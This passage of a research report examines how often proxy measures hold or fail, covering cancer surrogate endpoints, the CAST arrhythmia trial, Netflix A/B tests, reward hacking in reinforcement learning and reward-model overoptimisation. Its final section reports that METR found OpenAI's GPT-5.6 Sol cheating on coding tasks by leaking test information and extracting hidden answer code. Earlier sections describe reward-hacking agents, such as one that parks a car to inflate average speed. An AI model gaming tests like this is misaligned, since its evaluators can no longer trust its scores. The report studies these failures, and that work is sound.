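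In the US sample, only 3 of the 55 approvals used a surrogate with a high correlation in a robust analysis. Another 36 used surrogates that had no robust analysis, so the true share with a high correlation could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if none of those 36 would show one, to 71 per cent, if all of them would. Researchers may well study the most promising surrogates first, which would put the share nearer 5 per cent, but they may also study surrogates they doubt.

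The evidence for the tested surrogates is also incomplete. Only 5 of the 36 articles that Prasad and colleagues found tried to include unpublished trials, and those five analysed 352 of the 684 eligible trials. Drug companies have more reason to publish trials in which their drugs did well, so the missing trials could differ from those analysed.

*Uncertain magnitude of benefit* cites a review in which only 14 per cent of cancer drug approvals based on surrogates were followed by a demonstrated improvement in overall survival. That figure may understate how good the surrogates are, because a trial can miss a benefit that exists. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials in which the number of advanced cancers was a valid surrogate for deaths from cancer. The trials had a 76 per cent chance of detecting the effect on advanced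 cancers and a 37 per cent chance of detecting the effect on deaths. Many trials of a good surrogate would therefore show a significant improvement in the proxy but not in the goal.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The failure is much clearer when the proxy improves in a trial but the goal measurably gets worse. The best-known example is the ventricular arrhythmias mentioned earlier, which are extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors hoped that suppressing them after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths.

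Studies in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to show an effect on mortality. In 1982, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study that compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients. According to a description of the research hosted by Veeva, the pilot was also too small. The main trial, CAST, followed.

CAST enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers first gave patients the drugs openly and adjusted the doses to find those in whom at least one drug suppressed 80 to 90 per cent of the arrhythmia, according to 2 Minute Medicine. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, so the comparison included only people whose proxy the drugs could improve.

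In the trial, 432 patients received encainide and 323 received flecainide. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months. The table combines the death counts from NEJM Journal Watch (1991), the causes of death from Wiki Journal Club and the one-year figures from the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
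|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Death from a heart attack with cardiogenic shock (the heart can't pump enough blood) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Alive after one year | 90% | 95% |

About 37 more of the 755 treated patients died than the 26 or so expected at the placebo group's death rate. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the increase in total mortality as 2.5-fold (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Arrhythmic deaths rose 3.6-fold (1.7 to 7.9).

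In this report's terms, the result was a decline. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but increased the fatal arrhythmias that doctors had hoped to prevent. More data on untreated patients would not have revealed this surrogate paradox.

In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye called the results especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of arrhythmic death.

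*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors overextended the trial's finding from a narrow group of heart attack survivors to people with other heart conditions, such as diseases of the heart muscle, without direct supporting data. Whether a proxy holds or fails in one group, the result may not apply to others.

### Disease-free survival in colon cancer

Disease-free survival has a much better record as a proxy for overall survival in colon cancer. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) reviewed 18 articles containing 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival in colorectal cancer. It graded the quality of the evidence, including how many trials each evaluation used and how consistently they defined the endpoints. Only disease-free survival consistently had high-quality evidence, and that evidence applied to stage II and III colon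 cancer, which has not spread to distant organs.

The table shows the median R² (the share of variation in survival effects that each surrogate explains) and the correlation this implies. I calculated the last column, which gives the chance that a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on survival have the same sign, assuming the effects follow bell curves centred on zero.

| Surrogate | Setting | Median R² | Correlation | Chance of the same sign |
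|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival | Stage II/III | 0.92 | 0.96 | 91% |
| Progression-free survival | Metastatic | 0.55 | 0.74 | 77% |
| Tumour response | Metastatic | 0.33 | 0.57 | 69% |

A surrogate unrelated to survival would correctly predict the direction of a treatment's effect on survival 50 per cent of the time. Even tumour response does better, but acting on it would still lead to many mistakes. The real chances also depend on how many of the treatments help patients, which the table does not account for.

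The difference between the surrogates has a plausible causal explanation. After surgery removes a tumour, recurrence is often the eventual cause of death, so a treatment that prevents recurrence prevents many deaths. In metastatic disease, where the cancer has already spread, a drug may shrink tumours only briefly, or its side effects may offset the benefit, and patients whose cancer grows can switch to another treatment.

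Other cancers partly fit this explanation. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* also lists disease-free or relapse-free survival as a good surrogate after initial treatment for stomach cancer, melanoma and one type of breast cancer. But the stage of disease alone doesn't determine whether a surrogate is good. Healio reports that of the 15 high correlations Prasad and colleagues found, six came from metastatic disease and six from treatment given after surgery. In operable breast cancer, the disappearance of detectable tumour before surgery was not a good surrogate for later outcomes.

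Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints*, reviewed 63 studies across 20 types of cancer. They found that the strength of the association between tumour response and survival varied widely, with no clear pattern by type. Tumour response also seemed to track progression-free survival better than it tracked overall survival. Progression-free survival is itself a surrogate, so a surrogate can look better when researchers check it against another surrogate than when they check it against the goal.

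Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* that researchers must validate progression-free survival separately for each disease and each intervention. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints* likewise calls for reassessment, particularly for immunotherapy, which acts through the patient's immune system. A high correlation across trials of older drugs may not hold for a new class of drug.

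### Short-term metrics in online experiments

Companies that run websites and apps face a similar problem. In an A/B test, they show a changed version of their product to randomly chosen users and compare them with users who see the old one. They want to know the change's long-term effect but would rather not wait for it. Short-term results can mislead, because users may try a feature only while it is new, or click on something that later annoys them.

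Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how often short-term results mislead, using 200 past tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The tests included 1,098 arms, each a group of users who saw one changed version. The goal was the effect on a daily outcome averaged over 63 days. The proxy, which they call an auto-surrogate, was a prediction of that average from the first 14 days of the same outcome.

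The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. But Zhang and colleagues report that about 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would already have been right about 79 per cent of the time.

(The published figures don't quite fit together. About 86.5 per cent of the 14-day results were not significant. The methods must therefore have disagreed on at least 7.5 per cent of arms, which would limit agreement to 92.5 per cent.)

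The figures for launch decisions are more informative. Suppose the company launches every change with a significant positive effect, and the 63-day results would lead to 100 launches. Using the 14-day proxy instead, the company would make 65 of those launches, plus about 17 others whose 63-day effect was not significantly positive. In Netflix's data, none of these extra launches had a significantly negative effect at 63 days.

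Missing a third of the good changes may be acceptable, since teams can run more tests when each one is shorter. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 53 per cent more two-week tests would make up for the loss, while the shorter cycle could increase capacity by up to 300 per cent. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas tested would be as good as the current ones.

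This is a favourable case for a proxy because the first 14 days are also part of the goal, making up 22 per cent of the 63-day average. The same users also supply both measurements, so a group that happens to contain unusually keen viewers will score high on both. The study shows that two weeks predict two months fairly well, but Netflix wants people to subscribe for years, so its real goal may depend on what happens much later.

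A more recent paper on industry practice, *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), treats the Netflix result as evidence that more elaborate proxies have limited room for improvement. But practitioners who took part in the work said auto-surrogates may do poorly for new products, for radical changes to existing ones, and on platforms that can raise short-term revenue at the expense of engagement. Some outcomes, such as travel bookings, are also too rare to measure in a short test. *PROXIMA* (2026) notes that a proxy can work overall but fail for some segments of users, and proposes a method for finding those segments.

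Companies can also use past experiments to choose their proxies. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix combined several metrics into a new proxy, then used data from 123 past tests to compare launch rules based on the old and new proxies. The researchers picked those tests because they resembled the ones for which Netflix would use the proxy. This is sensible because it keeps future decisions close to the kinds of tests already studied. Netflix adopted the new proxy and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

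Most of these experiments make small changes to a product that already works, so they provide limited evidence about what happens when a proxy is maximised. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a proxy that includes the most important features is safe for small improvements but can still do great harm when maximised. The Netflix figures are therefore consistent with the view that proxies fail under heavy optimisation. Cancer trials have a similar limit because they compare treatments that doctors already consider reasonable, rather than searching all possible drugs for the one that shrinks tumours most.

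### What keeps proxy failure in check

People in these fields also have ways of noticing when a proxy fails. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that such constraints help determine how far a proxy diverges from its goal. The paper compares examples from government, business, neuroscience and ecology. In each, a "regulator", such as a government or a market, rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy.

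In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for dead rats, and later for rat tails. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their rats and the population surged.

John and colleagues think pressure towards this kind of failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to affect the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. They expect the pressure to be stronger in more complex systems, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this hypothesis.

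Proxies under pressure don't always fail, though. Some have a direct causal link to the goal that agents can't fake, as biologists assume for certain animal signals. Others become inflated but remain informative. If every student's grades rise by the same amount, for instance, employers can still use them to rank students. A regulator may also tolerate a weaker correlation if the proxy is still good enough for the regulator's purposes.

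John and colleagues also argue that proxies diverge less from their goals when the regulator faces selection. A company that rewards its staff for a misleading metric may lose money, and competitors with better metrics may replace it. In their account, managers' monitoring and market selection restrain proxy failure in companies, and natural selection restrains it in ecology. They expect failure to last longer and have wider effects in institutions that face few such constraints.

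Competition could help explain the Netflix results, since a company that kept launching changes its subscribers disliked would eventually lose subscribers. But competition can only select for what customers notice and care about, and it may act slowly. It also eliminates some companies whose proxies have failed, so the proxies of surviving companies may look more reliable than proxies in general.

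John and colleagues don't estimate how often these constraints succeed. They collected examples that somebody had already described as proxy failures, so the examples can't be used to calculate a success rate. In medicine, the main constraint is a trial that measures the goal itself. CAST was such a trial for encainide and flecainide, and it detected harm that the earlier studies of extra heartbeats had been too small to detect.

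## How often reward proxies have held in machine learning

Medical researchers have to run a long trial to find out whether a proxy worked. Machine-learning researchers can avoid the wait by defining the true reward, V, themselves. They train software on a proxy, U, without letting it use V, and plot how V changes as they optimize U more strongly. They can also optimize a proxy all the way to its maximum, which neither the cancer researchers nor Netflix did.

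### Randomly generated proxies

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to estimate how often the true reward starts to fall. The environments were small simulated worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side, in which an agent gains or loses points depending on where it goes.

For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random and set some of the values to zero. One function was the true reward, V. They mixed it with the other, R, to make ten proxies:

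U = (1 − t)V + tR

Here t lies between 0 and 1, and at t = 0 the proxy is the true reward. They measured each proxy's distance from V as the angle between them, after removing differences that couldn't affect how the rewards rank policies. At an angle of zero, U and V rank all policies identically. If V and R are equally long and perpendicular, t = 0.1 gives an angle of about 6 degrees, t = 0.5 gives 45 degrees and t = 0.9 gives 84 degrees.

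They then increased the optimisation pressure in steps, from a policy that acts at random to one that nearly maximises U. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. In the rest it never fell, though it may still have ended short of its maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues call the effect "common (albeit not universal)", but they count any drop from the peak, however small. A run in which V climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.7 counts as a failure, even though V ends well above where it started. This report counts a run as a decline only if it ends below its starting point. Any such run also ends below its peak, so at most 19.3 per cent of the cases were declines by this definition.

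This percentage can't be compared directly with the counting argument's predictions. That argument assumes the proxy is drawn from all possible functions, whereas every proxy here with t below 1 includes the true reward. Even R often resembles V, because in many of the environments both functions give positive points for reaching an end state and negative points elsewhere. The percentage also depends on the spread of values chosen for t.

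### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues' explanation uses the same geometry as the unhackability theorem, in which each reward has a direction of fastest increase in the space of action frequencies. The frequencies an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces. An agent that starts inside the solid moves in the direction that raises the proxy U fastest, and the true reward V rises too as long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from V's own. When the agent reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises U, which may lower V.

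For example, suppose an agent does two things with frequencies x and y. The goal is V = y, and the proxy is U = x + y, which is at a 45-degree angle to the goal. Neither x nor y can be negative, x + 2y can't exceed 2, and x can't exceed 1.2. An agent that starts with both at zero raises them equally until x = y = 0.67, where it reaches the limit x + 2y = 2. From there it can raise U only by lowering y to raise x. It ends at x = 1.2 and y = 0.4, so V rises from 0 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.4.

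If the proxy is instead U = x + 3y, which is 18 degrees from the goal, the agent hits the same face at y = 0.86 but slides the other way. It ends at y = 1, the highest possible value of V. Closer proxies are safer in this example, but the improvement comes in a single jump at about 27 degrees.

The preprint of the same paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), includes further tests in which proxies at larger angles produced larger and earlier drops. But the angle explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in the size of the drop, so the size also depends heavily on the shape of the environment. The number of states had no significant effect.

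The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that the angle between U and V is at most θ, the agent should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its fastest possible rate. With the 45-degree proxy above, the threshold is 71 per cent of the fastest rate. The rate falls to 32 per cent at the face, so the agent stops there, at the peak of V. With the 18-degree proxy, the threshold is 32 per cent and the rate falls to 14 per cent, so the agent again stops at the face. V is 0.86 there, and would have reached 1 if the agent had continued.

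In the experiments, this rule prevented every drop in true reward, but agents also missed some reward they could have gained. The average loss ranged from about 10 per cent in environments with random rules to about 44 per cent in grids with a cliff. With most of the proxies, true reward would never have dropped, so the rule often stopped agents that were still making progress. Karwowski and colleagues recommend such methods mainly when avoiding a drop is essential.

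### Proxies that people designed

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a designer imagines some ordinary range of behaviour and picks a reward that captures the goal within it. They call this behaviour the base policy, and it corresponds to the observed domain. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if maximising it can produce a lower true reward than the base policy does.

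*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and describes it as less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues used.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five proxies, all positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better. The last column shows the results when they penalised the software for straying from the base policy, using the type and strength of penalty that worked best.

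| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | Comes from a much smaller reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
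| Tomato watering | Treats standing in a sprinkler as watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Maximising the proxy led to worse results on the true goal in all five environments. In the traffic simulation, the software controls a few cars among human drivers where a slip road joins a motorway. Journeys normally take less time when average speed is higher. But the software learned to park a car on the slip road permanently, so that motorway traffic never had to slow down for merging cars. This raised the average speed, but the drivers stuck behind the parked car never reached their destinations.

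With the penalty, training on the same five proxies improved on the base policy. It achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training directly on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, and about 21 per cent in the pandemic simulation. So these proxies were useful near the observed domain but very poor guides far from it.

The results depended heavily on the penalty's strength. In the traffic simulation, cutting the strength of one version of the penalty to a quarter lowered the median true reward from −1,150 to −54,350. The researchers could find the best strength because they could measure the true reward, which people with an unmeasurable goal can't do.

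What the penalty measured also mattered. In the glucose simulation, penalising unusual situations worked, but penalising unusual actions did not improve on the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes the software's actions only a little, yet the effect adds up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

A theorem in the paper shows how much protection a correlation gives. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then:

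gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new behaviour is from the base policy. For example, it equals 1 if the software drops half of the base policy's behaviour and does everything in the other half twice as often. If χ² is 1, U rises by 0.6 and r is 0.9, then V must rise by at least 0.18. If r is only 0.5, then under the theorem V could fall by as much as 0.53.

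The guarantee holds only if the software never does anything the base policy never does. A correlation in the observed domain can therefore justify shifting towards the better parts of that domain but not leaving it, as sceptics about proxies have always said.

### Comparing designed and generated proxies

If sensible choices make a proxy more likely to hold, designed proxies should fail less often than randomly generated ones. Taken at face value, these two studies show the opposite, since all five designed proxies led to a decline and at most 19.3 per cent of the generated ones did. If both kinds failed 19.3 per cent of the time, all five designed proxies would fail only about one time in 3,700.

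The results differ mainly because the researchers wanted examples of failure. An appendix to *Correlated Proxies* explains that they tuned the training settings so that the software would optimise the proxy properly and reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it means the five failures out of five don't show how often proxies usually fail. The traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations also came from earlier work by Pan and colleagues, who had studied them as cases of reward hacking. Even in that work, according to Karwowski and colleagues, not all of the hand-built proxies led to reward hacking, though most did.

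The starting points also differ. Karwowski and colleagues start with an agent that acts at random, so its performance has little room to decline. The traffic software starts with a model of ordinary human driving, which is already much better than most alternatives.

A generated proxy includes every part of the true reward, mixed with something else, but the pandemic proxy is incomplete, like those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because it leaves out political cost.

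In a fair test, designers would write proxies for environments that nobody had selected for proxy failures, and researchers would compare these with random proxies that had the same correlation under the same base policy. Neither study does this, so neither shows how much a designer's knowledge improves the odds that a proxy stays correlated with its goal. The studies do show that the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers select the proxies and environments, which is a reason not to use either figure as a prior for proxies in general.

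### Reward models trained on preferences

The reward models that developers use to train chatbots come closer to being proxies selected only for their past correlation with the goal. Developers fit them to people's choices between pairs of answers, without anyone writing down why one answer is better. If the counting argument applied, a reward model should become useless as soon as training led the chatbot to give answers unlike those the reward model was fitted to.

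Later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

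They optimised the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, closely followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

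The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The formulas also show how far a downturn is from a decline. Under best-of-n, the gold reward returns to its starting value at twice the value of d where it peaked. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly. If the peak came at n = 1,000, the language model would have to write about 50 billion answers to each question before the gold reward was back where it began. Under reinforcement learning, the return comes at about 2.7 times the peak value of d, and training can cover that distance much more easily. (Both calculations assume that the curves keep their shape that far out.)

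So a proxy fitted only to past choices stayed useful well beyond its training data, but not indefinitely. Proxy models with more parameters or more training data reached higher gold rewards, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Gao and colleagues also point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the eventual fall in gold reward, because under such noise a higher proxy score is always better on average.

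The same shape appears when developers train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are versions of the open model Qwen3 with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gold reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

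That is very slow growth. They prove that, in a simplified model where answers' true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Even if p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit that the data impose only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the original model can't raise this limit.

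The bound is an upper limit on the true reward and doesn't imply that the true reward eventually falls. In the proof, the proxy is the average true reward given all the comparisons, so maximising it can't lower the expected true reward, for the same reason that ideal Bayesian beliefs avoid the problem. Trained reward models have no such guarantee. Aouad and colleagues fit their law to the peak of each curve, so the law doesn't show how often the gold reward fell afterwards.

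For the smallest proxies, a formula that grows with the square root of log M fits the data only slightly better than one that grows with log M itself, explaining 99.2 rather than 99.0 per cent of the variation. With noisy labels, the log M formula fits slightly better. The evidence for the square root is stronger for the larger proxies.

Whether a learned proxy fails can also depend on chance. *Correlated Proxies* reports five training runs that used the usual KL penalty at its best strength and differed only in their random seeds. Another language model judged the results against the base policy. The median win rate was 51.5 per cent, but one run's was only 12 per cent.

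All the gold rewards in these experiments are themselves proxies for what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train their language model on its supposedly true reward because they found that software could hack that reward too, given enough optimisation pressure. If a proxy model and a gold model make the same mistake, such as overrating long answers, the gold reward can keep rising while the answers get worse for people.

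### A recent case with no agreed true score

People who test current AI systems usually have no hidden true reward to check the score against, so they judge for themselves whether the system earned its score. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that depend almost entirely on that judgement.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Passing a task is a proxy for the ability to do the work.

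METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

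| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes equates finding the answer with doing the work. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

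The testers had a good causal reason to trust their score, because working code normally passes the tests. That reason holds as long as writing working code is the easiest way to pass. A model that is good enough at finding flaws in the test environment can pass by exploiting them instead, and the skills that make it better at the real task may also make it better at cheating.

METR doesn't report training Sol on its tasks, so this isn't an experiment in optimising the score. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat. It used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to assess Sol, and believed that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.
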